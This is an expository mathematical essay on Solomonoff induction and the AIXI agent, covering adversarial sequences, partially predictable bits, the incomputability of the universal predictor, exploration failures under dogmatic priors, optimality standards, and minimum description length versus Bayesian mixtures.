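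An adversary can make the universal predictor wrong on every bit. In *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, Dai (2009) imagines someone with a computer that can carry out infinitely many steps, who works out which bit the predictor will guess and makes the next bit the opposite. The rule "always guess 0" is then right whenever the predictor guesses 1. This happens infinitely often, because otherwise the data would be all ones from some step onwards and the predictor would learn to guess 1. So this trivial rule's lead over the predictor in correct guesses grows without limit.

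Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in the same discussion that the bound on log loss still holds, and that he would expect the forecasts to approach 1/2. The bound implies that he is right. The fair-coin hypothesis loses exactly one bit per step, and a predictor that gives the correct bit a probability of 1/2 − δ loses at least 1 + 2.88δ bits. If the fair coin has a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰, the predictor's total loss exceeds the coin's by at most 10 bits, so the δ's add up to less than 3.5. The forecasts are therefore nearly those of a fair coin, which seems a reasonable response to such an opponent. Problems arise when a guess depends on a tiny difference from 1/2.

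In a reply to Aram (2022), in *Hutter's decision-theoretic argument for Solomonoff induction*, Hutter points to a field called prediction with expert advice. It assumes nothing about the sequence and restricts only the predictors with which one compares oneself. He notes that Bayesian mixtures remain suitable there for log loss, but not for other losses. A standard method for guesses gives each strategy a weight, cuts the weight by a fixed factor after each mistake, and follows a strategy drawn at random in proportion to the weights. An opponent who has to fix each bit before the draw can't exploit small differences. If one tunes the factor to n rounds, the expected number of mistakes exceeds that of any strategy with prior weight w by at most

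√(n ln(1/w) / 2).

For a strategy with weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and a million rounds, this is about 5,900. In the example with the 0.6 coin, the method would soon favour the hypothesis that predicts 1, because it scores hypotheses by mistakes instead of log loss.

Such a method can do more than a constant worse than a competitor, contrary to a suggestion mentioned in the post *A math problem I'm trying to figure out now*. On fair coin tosses, every guesser is right half the time on average, but the better of "always 0" and "always 1" averages about 0.4√n more correct guesses than that in n tosses, or 400 more in a million. So for any guesser, there are sequences on which it trails one of the two by at least that much. The post also reports that the method is not lower semicomputable when applied to all lower semicomputable randomised strategies.

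### Sequences that are predictable only in part

Many sequences contain some bits that follow a rule and others that no hypothesis captures. Suppose each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, as in 00 11 00 00 11, and the odd-numbered bits come from a source outside the class. Anyone who has noticed the pattern can predict every even-numbered bit with certainty, and ideally M would learn to do so.

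The regret bound doesn't guarantee that the mixture M learns to predict bits that follow a rule, because it covers the loss on all the bits together. Suppose each even-numbered bit copies the bit before it. On some stretch of data, one hypothesis gives each odd-numbered bit a probability of 0.5 and its copy a probability of 1, or 0.5 for the pair. Another gives them 0.9 and 0.6, or 0.54 for the pair, so it gains weight relative to the first although it predicts the copies worse. A third hypothesis that combined the second's forecasts for the odd-numbered bits with the copying rule would soon overtake both, and the class contains such a combination for any single computable rival. But a new rival can always take the place of the last, and the class need not contain a hypothesis that combines the copying rule with M's own forecasts for the odd-numbered bits.

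In 2011, Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed that M's forecasts tend to 1 on the bits that a computable pattern fixes, provided the forecasts for 0 and 1 are rescaled to add up to 1. Without rescaling, this can fail. For repeated bits, they found sequences on which the missing probability stays above a fixed fraction of the total at infinitely many even-numbered steps. The forecast for the wrong bit still tends to 0 there, but the forecast for the right bit doesn't tend to 1. This account comes from Bauwens and Kuznetsov's *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026). They caution that the positive result relies on a proof cited as a private communication, of which they found no public version. They add that the negative result uses a different definition of M, and they think it carries over to some universal semimeasures but not to all.

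Bauwens and Kuznetsov give their own proof for the rescaled forecasts and the first convergence rates. The main idea is to construct a hypothesis B that puts its probability wherever M makes repeated mistakes. For each string x that obeys the pattern and has only one permitted next bit, let w(x) be the probability M gives to x followed by the forbidden bit. A sequence can break the pattern for the first time only once, so the w(x) sum to at most 1.

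We fix a whole number C and start with B = 0. Whenever C points on one path all satisfy w(x) > B(x)/C, we add just enough probability δ along that path to make the inequality fail at one of them. This lowers the excess w(x) − B(x)/C by δ/C at each of the C points, and so by δ in total. The w(x) add up to at most 1, so the total excess removed, and hence the total probability added, is at most 1. B is therefore a semimeasure. When the process is complete, every path has fewer than C points at which w(x) exceeds B(x)/C.

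Where the pattern permits only one next bit, B can pass all its probability on to that bit. By dominance, M gives 0 and 1 together, as next bits, at least a fixed fraction c of B(x). The rescaled forecast for the forbidden bit is therefore at most w(x)/(c B(x)), so it exceeds 1/(cC) at fewer than C points. Running the construction for many values of C at once bounds the number of errors of each size.

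For a pattern that a k-bit program can check, the resulting bound on the sum of the squared errors is of the order of k⁴ · 4ᵏ. The errors themselves can add up to infinity. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that even the pattern "every even-numbered bit is 0" admits longer and longer strings on which the errors at those bits add up to at least the order of

log N / (log log N)²,

where N is the length of the string. On a fully computable sequence with a k-bit program, by contrast, all the errors together add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant. An unpredictable companion therefore makes even very easy bits harder to learn.

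The exponential factor 4ᵏ makes the bound useless for all but the shortest patterns. Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't know whether a polynomial bound is possible in general, but they prove one for classification, where the sequence alternates between inputs and labels, and a fixed rule computes the labels from the inputs. If a k-bit program computes the label within a fixed computable time limit, the squared errors on the labels add up to at most the order of k³(log k)⁴, whatever the inputs are. Their example is telling black-and-white films from colour films. The rule is simple, but any realistic source of films would be extremely complex, and Solomonoff's bound would have to include that complexity.

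The proof adapts the halving method, which starts with 2ᵏ candidate rules and follows the majority of the remaining rules at each step. Every mistake eliminates at least half of them, so the method makes at most k mistakes. Ignoring constants, the sum for a 20-bit rule is then at most a few million, while the general bound is more than 10¹⁷.

All these results concern bits that the pattern fixes completely. *Two Questions about Solomonoff Induction* also considers a sequence in which fair coin tosses alternate with bits chosen by an adversary who sees all the previous bits. The post leaves open whether M's forecasts for the tosses must converge to 1/2.

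### The Busy Beaver sequence

The nth Busy Beaver number, BB(n), is the largest number of steps that a halting Turing machine with n states can take. BB grows faster than any computable function. Dai considers the sequence of BB(1) ones, then a 0, then BB(2) ones, a 0, BB(4) ones, a 0, and so on, with the argument doubling each time. No program can print the whole sequence, although every finite beginning of it has a program that prints it.

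A mathematician who knows how the sequence is defined is certain that another 0 will come, but towards the end of each long run of ones, M assigns a probability near 1 to there being no more 0s. Any computable hypothesis that assigns probability 1 to another 0 also gives a computable distribution over when it will come, so a program can calculate a step by which, under that hypothesis, the 0 will almost certainly have appeared. Later runs last far longer than that. By the end of such a run, most of the weight is on hypotheses under which only ones follow.

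This knowledge doesn't help the mathematician forecast the next bit. If a program can reproduce the mathematician's forecasts, some hypothesis in the class makes the same forecasts, and M's log loss exceeds the mathematician's by at most a constant. Dai proposes a betting game in which the knowledge lets the mathematician win. In each round, a bet on 0 pays 1 if the next bit is 0 and nothing otherwise, while a bet on 1 pays 2⁻¹⁰⁰ whatever the next bit is. The mathematician always bets on 1, because the tiny payments add up to vastly more than 1 before the next 0 arrives.

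Someone who bets using M chooses 0 whenever M gives it a probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Dai estimates, ignoring machine-dependent constants, that this happens after every run length that takes fewer than 100 bits to describe given the earlier runs, such as twice the last run's length or its square. The actual length soon takes more than 100 bits to describe, so all these bets fail. Each loses only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but the runs never end, so the total loss has no limit.

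The loss is nevertheless proportionally negligible. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ descriptions shorter than 100 bits, so the loss in each run is at most about one unit, and the mathematician's winnings in the same run soon far exceed that. Dai anticipates this objection and suggests a slower sequence, in which each run length is the smallest number that takes more than 100 bits to describe given the earlier ones. By the same reckoning, someone who follows M would then bet on 0 at almost every step but on 1 when the 0 comes. Always betting on 0, or always betting on 1, would earn more. But this sequence is defined using M's own measure of complexity, so it is in effect another sequence chosen by an adversary.

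Dai concludes that a reasoner who follows a program need not limit its beliefs to computable probabilities, since it may be able to prove that one bet has a higher expected payoff than another without computing either payoff. But in the Busy Beaver case, the reasoner's advantage over M also depends on being told the definition. No finite stretch of ones and zeros could establish that definition, and none of M's hypotheses could express it in full.

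### Why no program can include every computable truth

Hilary Putnam published his diagonal argument in 1963 to criticize the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction. Putnam required that a universal method eventually detect every computable pattern and that a program be able to carry it out. He proved that no method can meet both requirements.

The proof uses the construction from the first section, in which a program builds a sequence D by always appending a bit to which a computable predictor p assigns probability at most 1/2. On D, p has a log loss of at least one bit per step, while a fixed program that prints D has none, so p's regret relative to that program grows without limit.

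A program may be unable to decide whether a forecast is exactly 1/2, because it computes the forecast only to within some margin. But with a margin of 0.01, it can always find a bit to which p assigns probability at most 0.51, so p still loses at least 0.97 bits per step.

The sequence D can be very simple. For example, Laplace's rule gives a 1 the probability (number of ones + 1)/(n + 2) after n bits. If D takes a 0 whenever the two forecasts are equal, its first bit is 0. The forecast for a 1 then falls to 1/3, so the next bit is 1. The forecast returns to 1/2, so the next bit is 0. D keeps alternating, 010101…, and Laplace's rule never predicts it better than chance.

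One can add D to the predictor, for example by giving half the weight to p and half to the program for D. The new predictor learns D, but it is also computable, so it has its own diagonal sequence. Every computable predictor is therefore misspecified for some computable truth.

M escapes the argument because it is not computable. As the first section explained, though, a program can approximate the values M(x) from below, and one might hope that this would be enough to make the predictor usable. It isn't, because a forecast is a ratio of two such values, and lower bounds on both don't give a lower bound on the ratio. Leike and Hutter first proved that M's forecasts are not lower semicomputable. Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof:

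1. Suppose a program could produce rising lower bounds on M's forecasts. Let it examine runs of ones of every length in parallel until it finds a length t₀ after which M gives another 1 a probability above 1/2. It must find one, because the endless run of ones is computable and M learns it.
2. Print t₀ ones and then a 0. Now search for a length t₁ such that, after this beginning and t₁ further ones, M again gives another 1 a probability above 1/2. This search also succeeds, because the beginning followed by ones forever is computable too.
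3. Print those t₁ ones and another 0, and continue in the same way forever.

The procedure is a program that prints an infinite sequence, so M's forecasts must converge on it. But M assigned probability greater than 1/2 to a 1 at each of the infinitely many zeros, so the assumption was false.

M's forecasts are only limit-computable, which means that a program can produce estimates that converge to each forecast, but the next estimate may be no closer than the last. Anyone making a prediction has to stop at some estimate. If a program decides when to stop, the resulting predictor is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program can decide this, Sterkenburg sees little sense in calling the predictor attainable.

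Greater computing power doesn't help either. Sterkenburg notes that both proofs still work if predictors can use answers to the halting problem, and at every higher level of computability. Dai gives a similar argument for definitions in general. For any precisely definable probability distribution P over finite objects, we can describe an object as the first in some standard order to which P gives less than a certain extremely small probability. This description is short, so a prior that truly favoured short descriptions would have to give the object a larger probability than P does.

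### Computable approximations

Defenders of the theory therefore cannot appeal both to computable approximations of M and to agreement in the limit, which is the dilemma mentioned in the last section. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, derives it from Putnam's result. Any approximation someone can use is a computable measure, so it gives probability 0 to its own diagonal sequence. A second approximation may give that sequence a positive probability, in which case Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not guarantee that the two will merge.

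For example, suppose p′ treats every bit as a fair coin toss, while p gives half its weight to the fair coin and half to "always 0". If the data are all zeros, then after ten bits p assigns probability 0.999 to all later bits being zero, while p′ always assigns this event probability 0. Their disagreement approaches the maximum possible as both are updated on the same data. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that generalises this example. If some event has positive probability under p but not under p′, then p assigns positive probability to this kind of polarisation.

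One could admit only approximations that agree on which events have probability 0. Neth answers that these would all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, even though a universal prior was meant to avoid such assumptions. Another reply is that a person could hold the incomputable prior and use approximations only to report it. Neth doubts that anyone could hold such a prior, because a physical reasoner can presumably represent and act on only computable probabilities.

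The dilemma is real, but how much it matters in practice depends on how hard the data are to compute. Suppose two approximations both include every hypothesis that runs within some generous time limit. If the true hypothesis is one of these, both converge to it with probability 1, and so agree in the limit, whichever machines they started from. They can keep disagreeing only if at least one of them leaves out the true hypothesis.

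Some machine-learning researchers nevertheless treat Solomonoff's predictor as an ideal for practical systems. Sterkenburg cites *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya et al., 2024) as a recent example of approximating the theory by limiting the number of computation steps. Such an approximation approaches M as the limit grows, but at any finite limit it is a computable predictor with a diagonal sequence. The same is true of any neural network, regardless of its size or training.

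He also discusses a 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues, who set a neural network's parameters at random and examined which functions it computed. Simple functions came up far more often than complicated ones. A function's probability roughly followed 2^(−K̃), where K̃ measures its complexity using a common data compression method. Mingard and colleagues likened this to Solomonoff induction, which also gives simpler hypotheses exponentially more weight.

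Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but thinks the comparison adds little. The network favours whatever one particular compression method makes short, and it is more useful to ask which data that preference suits. M seemed ideal because of the theorem that it converges for every computable truth. No computable predictor has this property, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one approximation of M to another.

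Sterkenburg is right about convergence, but a weaker guarantee still holds. On any data, the total log loss of a computable mixture over a limited class exceeds that of each hypothesis ν in the class by at most log₂(1/w(ν)) bits. Adding hypotheses extends this guarantee to them, but slightly lowers the weights of the old ones. Sterkenburg would reply that "include as many hypotheses as possible" is little advice to get from so much mathematics, and it does leave open which hypotheses to add first.

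## Does an agent that acts on the mixture learn to act well?

An agent that acts on a mixture does not always learn to act well, even if the true hypothesis has positive prior weight. It learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may never try the actions that would bring more reward. Whether it learns to act well depends on its prior, how much weight it gives to distant rewards, and whether it can undo its mistakes.

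### Actions, rewards and value

At each step the agent chooses an action and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A policy π is a rule that chooses the next action from the history of actions and percepts so far. The hypotheses are now environments. An environment ν takes the agent's actions as input and gives the percepts e₁…e_t that follow the actions a₁…a_t the probability

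ν(e₁…e_t ‖ a₁…a_t).

Later actions cannot affect earlier percepts. The mixture ξ is again the weighted sum over a countable class of environments, and dominance holds for every sequence of actions. Only percepts change the posterior weights, because the environments assign no probabilities to the agent's actions.

An agent also has to compare rewards that come at different times. Let γ_k be the weight it gives to the reward r_k at step k, and let Γ_t be the sum of these weights from step t onwards, which must be finite. If h is the history before step t, the value of π in ν is

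V(π, ν | h) = E[γ_t r_t + γ_{t+1} r_{t+1} + …] / Γ_t,

where E is the average over everything that can happen when π acts in ν after h. Dividing by Γ_t keeps the value between 0 and 1. With a discount of 0.9, each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before it. A reward of 0.5 at every step then has a value of 0.5, and the current step makes up a tenth of that.

Without discounting, there may be no best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives the example of an action that gives a reward only the first time the agent takes it. If that happens at step t, the reward is 1 − 1/t. The agent should take the action eventually, but waiting one more step is always better.

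AIXI follows a policy with the highest value under a universal mixture, which here covers all lower semicomputable environments. The mixture's value for a policy is an average over the environments with their posterior weights:

V(π, ξ | h) = Σ w(ν | h) V(π, ν | h).

### What the agent learns about its own policy

Suppose the agent follows π in an environment μ from the class. With probability 1, the value that the mixture assigns to π then converges to the true value:

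V(π, ξ | h) − V(π, μ | h) → 0.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* derives this convergence of values from Blackwell and Dubins's theorem. A history's probability is the product of the probabilities that π assigns to its actions and those that the environment assigns to its percepts. The action probabilities are the same under ξ and μ, so the mixture gives every history at least w(μ) times its true probability. By the theorem, the two measures on histories therefore merge. A value is the expectation of a number between 0 and 1, so the values under ξ and μ differ by at most the largest difference between the probabilities that the two measures give to the same event. This difference tends to 0 as the measures merge.

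According to the thesis, Hutter's 2005 book contains a weaker version, in which the difference tends to 0 only in mean. Both versions apply to AIXI's own policy, so AIXI learns how much reward to expect from its own behaviour.

The proof requires data from the policy whose value is in question. The theorem also holds for a second policy π′, but its probability-1 guarantee is over the histories that π′ produces. If the agent follows π, every history it sees may belong to the exceptional set, which has probability 0 under π′. For example, an agent that always plays safe never produces a history that has positive probability under "always take the risk", so even after a million steps, the theorem doesn't constrain the mixture's forecasts for the risky action.

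A policy that has at least a 1 percent chance of taking an action at every step supplies the missing data. Merging makes the error in the joint forecast of the next action and percept tend to 0. Any error in the forecast of the percept that follows that action contributes at least a hundredth of its size to this joint error, so it must also tend to 0. AIXI, however, explores only when it expects exploring to increase its total reward.

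False hypotheses that keep posterior weight do not harm a passive predictor, because they predict the whole future correctly. For an agent, their predictions are correct only for the policy it follows. They can be wrong about the results of any other action, and their posterior weights then affect whether the agent ever tries one.

### A safe action and a risky one

Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can choose between two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The risky action gives a reward of 1 in a good environment and 0 in a bad one, and the agent assigns probability p = 0.4 to the good environment.

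If the risky choice is irreversible, an agent that takes it receives a reward of 1 at every later step in the good environment and 0 in the other. Taking the risk is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4 and playing safe is worth 0.5, so the agent plays safe. Both environments assign probability 1 to the resulting reward, so their weights stay at 0.4 and 0.6. The agent therefore faces the same decision at every step and always plays safe. Its forecasts are perfect, and the mixture's value for its policy is correct. But if the environment is good, the agent receives only half the reward it could have had.

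With p = 0.6 the agent would take the risk at once, and in the bad environment it would earn nothing from then on. No policy does well in both environments, because an agent can tell them apart only by making the irreversible choice.

Now suppose that one trial reveals the environment and that the agent can go back to the safe action afterwards. A successful trial is worth 1, since the agent keeps taking the risky action. A failed trial costs one step's reward and leaves a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Trying is therefore better than playing safe if

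p + 0.45(1 − p) > 0.5,

which means p > 1/11. With p = 0.4, the agent tries the risky action immediately and from the next step onwards acts as well as if it had known the environment all along. With p = 0.05 it never tries, although a failed trial would cost it 0.5 once and a successful one would bring in an extra 0.5 at every step.

For a general discount γ, the agent tries the risky action if the odds in favour of the good environment exceed 1 − γ. Under the universal weights, each extra bit in the good environment's program halves these odds. With a discount of 0.9, the agent never tries the risky action if that program is four bits longer than the bad environment's. With a discount of 0.99, it never does so if the difference is seven bits. Four extra bits would raise the bound on a predictor's total log loss by only four bits, but they can halve this agent's reward at every step.

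### Dogmatic priors

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that a universal prior can hold AIXI to almost any behaviour. They start with an arbitrary computable policy π and a universal mixture ξ. They then define an environment ν that produces percepts exactly as ξ does while the agent follows π. As soon as the agent deviates, ν pays 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The new mixture is

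ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. It still gives every environment in the class a positive weight, so it is universal.

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probabilities to its percepts, so their posterior weights stay at 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε) however much data comes in. A deviation earns nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its value is at most ε/(1 + ε) < ε. Continuing with π has the same value as under ξ. Whenever that value exceeds ε, π's next action is the only optimal one.

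Suppose that π is "do nothing" and ε is 0.01. If doing nothing is worth 0.02 under the original mixture, the agent does nothing, because any other action is worth at most 0.0099. The agent never finds out that there is no hell, because it would have to deviate from π to do so.

The same change of prior would have little effect on a predictor's performance. ξ′ gives every string of percepts at least 1/200 of the probability that ξ gives it, which adds at most about 7.6 bits to the total log loss over an infinite sequence. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can have no counterpart to the invariance theorem.

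One example of the damage is a prediction task that pays 1 for each correctly guessed bit, with a policy π that gets only every third bit right. Under the dogmatic prior for π, AIXI follows π and averages 1/3 per bit, while random guessing would average 1/2. By the on-policy theorem, it also learns to predict its own failures correctly. If the agent cares only about the next reward, the prospect of hell doesn't affect its choices, and AIXI succeeds at the task.

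To rule out such priors, one could require that the machine behind the prior and some reference machine have short interpreters for each other, but Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine. Their estimates also suggest that the requirement would not exclude the dogmatic prior for π if π is simple. One interpreter takes about log₂(1/ε) bits, or 7 bits here, and the other is little longer than the programs for π and ε.

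The requirement works better against their second example, the indifference prior, which applies to an agent that cares only about its first m steps. The prior's machine reads m random bits at the start of each program and uses them to scramble the agent's first m actions (with two possible actions, a 1 swaps them). Averaged over all the scramblings, the percepts do not depend on the actions, so every policy is optimal and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Any interpreter for the reference machine is longer than m bits, like every other program on this machine, so the requirement excludes the machine if m is large.

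### In what sense is AIXI optimal?

AIXI maximises expected reward under its own prior, so an AIXI with a dogmatic prior acts correctly by that standard. Researchers have also looked for standards that do not depend on the prior.

Hutter (2002) proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that an agent that maximises a mixture's value is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy has at least as high a value in every environment of the class and a higher value in at least one. The proof is that such a policy would have a higher weighted average value than the agent's own, which is already the maximum.

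Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Suppose some policy π̃ did at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one. Then there is a history that both policies can reach where they first choose different actions. Some environment reproduces the percepts in that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the next action is the one π would take, and 0 forever otherwise. π does better than π̃ in this environment, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even if π is not, because a program for it needs only a finite history and one action. An agent that always does nothing is therefore as Pareto optimal as AIXI.

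Another standard is the intelligence measure of Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which scores a policy by its value under a universal mixture before any data. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test uses the same mixture as the agent. But Leike and Hutter prove that, with a suitable universal prior, AIXI's score on a fixed test can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. With a discount of 0.9, the rewards after step 44 make up less than 1 percent of the initial value, so a prior that determines the first 44 actions fixes the score to within 0.01. Under some universal mixtures, a policy of doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can.

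Leike and Hutter cite a 2011 theorem by Lattimore and Hutter that no policy's value approaches the best achievable value in the long run in every computable environment. The argument is short for a policy that has a discount of 0.9 and doesn't randomise. Suppose the safe action pays 0.5 and the risky one pays 0. If the agent takes the risky action infinitely often, its value is at most 0.45 each time it does so, while the best is 0.5, so its value does not converge to the best. If the agent stops taking the risky action after some step T, consider a second environment that is identical up to T but in which the risky action pays 1 afterwards. The agent receives the same percepts in both environments, so it also never takes the risky action after T in the second, and it earns half of what it could.

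Under a weaker standard, the shortfall only has to tend to 0 when averaged over all steps so far. An agent that keeps exploring, but more and more rarely, can meet it. AIXI does not, and Leike and Hutter credit the proof to Laurent Orseau. They attribute the failure to discounting, which forces the agent to start collecting reward before it knows much. It therefore relies on its prior early on, explores too little and keeps the prior's biases.

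Oddly, an agent can satisfy even this weaker standard by falling into a trap. If the agent in the irreversible example takes the risk in the bad environment, its value is 0 from then on. Since 0 is also the best value still available, the agent counts as optimal.

### Where mixture agents do become optimal

Hutter's 2002 paper also contains a positive result for agents that count all rewards over a fixed lifetime equally. He calls policies self-optimising for a class of environments if their average reward per step approaches the best possible in every environment in the class as the lifetime grows. If any policies are self-optimising for a class, the policies that maximise the mixture's value are too.

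A policy's shortfall in an environment is the best possible average reward minus the policy's own. By definition, the mixture agent has the smallest weighted sum of shortfalls over the class. If some other policy's shortfalls all tend to 0, its weighted sum does too, and so does the mixture agent's. The mixture agent's shortfall in μ, multiplied by w(μ), is one term of that sum and cannot exceed it, so it also tends to 0.

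The shortfall itself is then at most the other policy's weighted sum divided by w(μ). If the true hypothesis is 100 bits long, 1/w(μ) is about 10³⁰, whereas Solomonoff's bound contains only the logarithm of that number, about 69. The reversible example shows that the shortfall can indeed depend on w(μ) in this way. An agent that counts all the rewards in a lifetime of m steps equally tries the risky action only if p > 1/(m + 1). A lifetime of 20 steps is enough when p = 0.05, but about 10³⁰ steps are needed when p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

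The theorem does not apply to AIXI, because no policy is self-optimising for the class of all computable environments. That class contains both versions of the irreversible example, and any policy earns less than the optimal reward in at least one of them.

It does apply to ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the next percept depends only on the last percept (the state) and the action. The process is ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1, so no mistake is permanent. Hutter describes a simple self-optimising policy for a lifetime of m steps. It acts at random for about m^(2/3) steps, estimates the transition probabilities, and then does whatever is best according to these estimates. If m is a million, exploring takes about 10,000 steps, or 1 percent of the lifetime, and the estimates have errors of around 1 percent. A mixture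 over a countable class of such processes therefore also gives an agent that becomes optimal on average, whatever its weights. Leike and Hutter name this class as an exception to their negative results. It can't include a dogmatic environment, because an agent that enters hell can never leave, which makes the environment non-ergodic.

For discounted rewards, Hutter also requires the agent to look further and further ahead as it gets older, which means that γ_{k+1}/γ_k must tend to 1. The weights 1/k² satisfy this condition, but a constant discount such as 0.9 does not. In the reversible example with p = 0.05, an agent with a discount of 0.9 never tries the risky action. With the weights 1/k², it first tries the risky action at step 37, when one lost reward is small compared with all the rewards still to come.

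AIXI uses the same kind of mixture as Solomonoff's predictor, but it inherits the predictor's guarantee only for the percepts that follow its own actions. There is no comparable guarantee that those actions are good in every computable environment, and Orseau's result rules out even the weaker long-run standard. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report on how AI might develop beyond human level, with Hutter, Orseau and Wyeth among its co-authors, calls Universal AI, the theory to which AIXI belongs, "theoretically well understood". That is fair because AIXI has an exact definition and researchers have proved a good deal about it, including where it fails.

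### Missing probability: death or ignorance?

AIXI's mixture includes semimeasures, whose probabilities can sum to less than one. A predictor can rescale its forecasts to make up for the missing probability, but an agent has to decide what utility to assign to it.

The usual definition of value counts only the rewards that arrive before the percepts stop. This treats the missing probability as a chance of death, after which the agent receives 0 forever. Wyeth and Hutter illustrate it with a "perilous" environment in which action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 ends the interaction with probability 1/2 and otherwise gives a reward of 2. If the rewards at successive steps have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth only 2/3.

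Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability is a chance of dying. They find it just as natural to treat it as ignorance, meaning that a hypothesis has stopped making predictions. A semimeasure then represents a set of probability measures, each of which distributes the missing probability differently over the possible continuations. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate a policy by its lowest expected value over this set, which they compute with the Choquet integral, a formula from the theory of imprecise probability.

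If 0 is the lowest possible reward, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, and the two interpretations give the same value. In the perilous environment the lowest reward is 1, so the agent can count on at least 1 at every step, and its preference changes:

| Treatment of the missing probability | Value of always taking action 1 | Value of always taking action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 |
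| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 1 | 4/3 |
| Rescaled forecasts | 1 | 2 |

The death interpretation also makes the agent's choices depend on where zero falls on the reward scale. If we subtract 3 from every reward in the perilous environment, action 1 gives −2 and action 2 gives −1. Always taking action 1 then has value −2 and always taking action 2 has value −1/3, so the agent switches to action 2. If no probability were missing, subtracting a constant could never change its preference. Wyeth and Hutter cite a 2016 study by Martin, Everitt and Hutter, which found that agents with only negative rewards behave suicidally because death, which has value 0, is the best outcome available to them. Under the ignorance interpretation, subtracting 3 lowers both values by 3 and leaves the preference unchanged.

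This seems a good reason to prefer the ignorance interpretation, at least for an agent whose reward scale has no natural zero. That interpretation also has the technical advantage that if a program can approximate a non-negative, continuous utility function from below, a program can also approximate the resulting optimal value from below. This generally fails under the death interpretation with negative rewards. But Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and they suggest looking for a well-founded way to rescale the forecasts instead.

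The choice of interpretation matters most for actions the agent has not tried. If the agent keeps taking an action, the missing probability for that action tends to 0, because the mixture's forecasts converge to true probabilities that add up to 1. If the agent never takes an action, the missing probability need not shrink, so under the death interpretation the agent may avoid the action forever because of a risk of death that doesn't exist.

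## Is it better to act on one hypothesis than on the whole mixture?

Averaging over the whole mixture gives better guarantees for prediction, and for a single decision it gives the highest expected reward under the agent's own weights. Over a long series of decisions, an agent that acts on one hypothesis at a time can get more reward because it may try actions that look poor on average, but trying such actions also leads it into traps.

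An agent that averages, such as AIXI, picks the policy with the highest value under the mixture. An agent can instead act on one hypothesis at a time, doing whatever would be best if that hypothesis were true. It can choose the hypothesis with the highest posterior weight, draw one at random with probabilities equal to the posterior weights, or optimistically choose the plausible hypothesis under which it could get the most reward.

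The hypothesis with the highest posterior weight maximises w(ν) ν(x), so it minimises

log₂(1/w(ν)) + log₂(1/ν(x)).

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis, and the second is the number needed to describe the data using that hypothesis, so the rule is called minimum description length (MDL). Poland and Hutter, in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, point out that much of machine learning roughly follows this rule. For example, an engineer trains a neural network with a penalty for complexity and then uses that one network for every forecast.

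### Predicting with the best hypothesis

MDL's forecasts also converge to the true probabilities with probability 1 if μ has positive prior weight. Poland and Hutter prove this for two versions of the rule. The static version finds the best hypothesis for the data x and uses its forecast. The dynamic version finds the best hypothesis separately for x followed by each possible next bit. It gives the bit b probability T(xb) / (T(x0) + T(x1)), where T(x) is the largest value of w(ν) ν(x) over all hypotheses ν.

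For the dynamic version, the expected squared errors add up to at most

1/w(μ) + ln(1/w(μ)).

The corresponding bound for the mixture is ln(1/w(μ)). (Both sums count the error on 0 and the error on 1 separately, so Solomonoff's factor of ½ disappears.) If w(μ) is 2⁻²⁰, the bound is about 1,049,000 for MDL and 14 for the mixture. The bound for the static version of MDL is also on the order of 1/w(μ).

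The logarithm comes from dominance, as in Solomonoff's proof, because T(x) is at least w(μ) μ(x). The other term comes from rescaling. Different hypotheses may be best for x0 and x1, so T(x0) + T(x1) can exceed T(x). These excesses sum to at most 1 over all strings, but the expected error multiplies each one by μ(x)/T(x), which can be as large as 1/w(μ).

MDL can actually do this badly. In Poland and Hutter's example there are N hypotheses, each with weight 1/N. The true one predicts ones forever. Each of the others predicts its first 0 at a different step, from step 1 to step N − 1, and only zeros after that. At each of these steps, exactly one surviving hypothesis predicts a 0. Dynamic MDL compares it with the best hypothesis that predicts a 1, and because the two have equal weight, it gives each bit a probability of 1/2. With N = 2²⁰, the squared errors add up to about 524,000, half of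 1/w(μ).

The mixture does much better because its prediction depends on how many hypotheses agree. At the first step, only one hypothesis in a million predicts a 0. The mixture's squared errors add up to about 1.3 over the whole sequence. Static MDL does worst if it breaks ties in favour of the hypothesis whose ones stop soonest, because it then wrongly assigns probability 1 to a 0 about a million times in a row.

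This prior gives "ones forever" no more weight than any of its million rivals. On an ordinary universal machine, "ones forever" would have one of the shortest programs, so MDL would choose it almost at once. But Poland and Hutter also cite a class of fixed-bias coins only, for which the error is again on the order of 1/w(μ). For models with continuous parameters, they report that MDL and the mixture perform similarly if the data are i.i.d. and the prior is reasonable.

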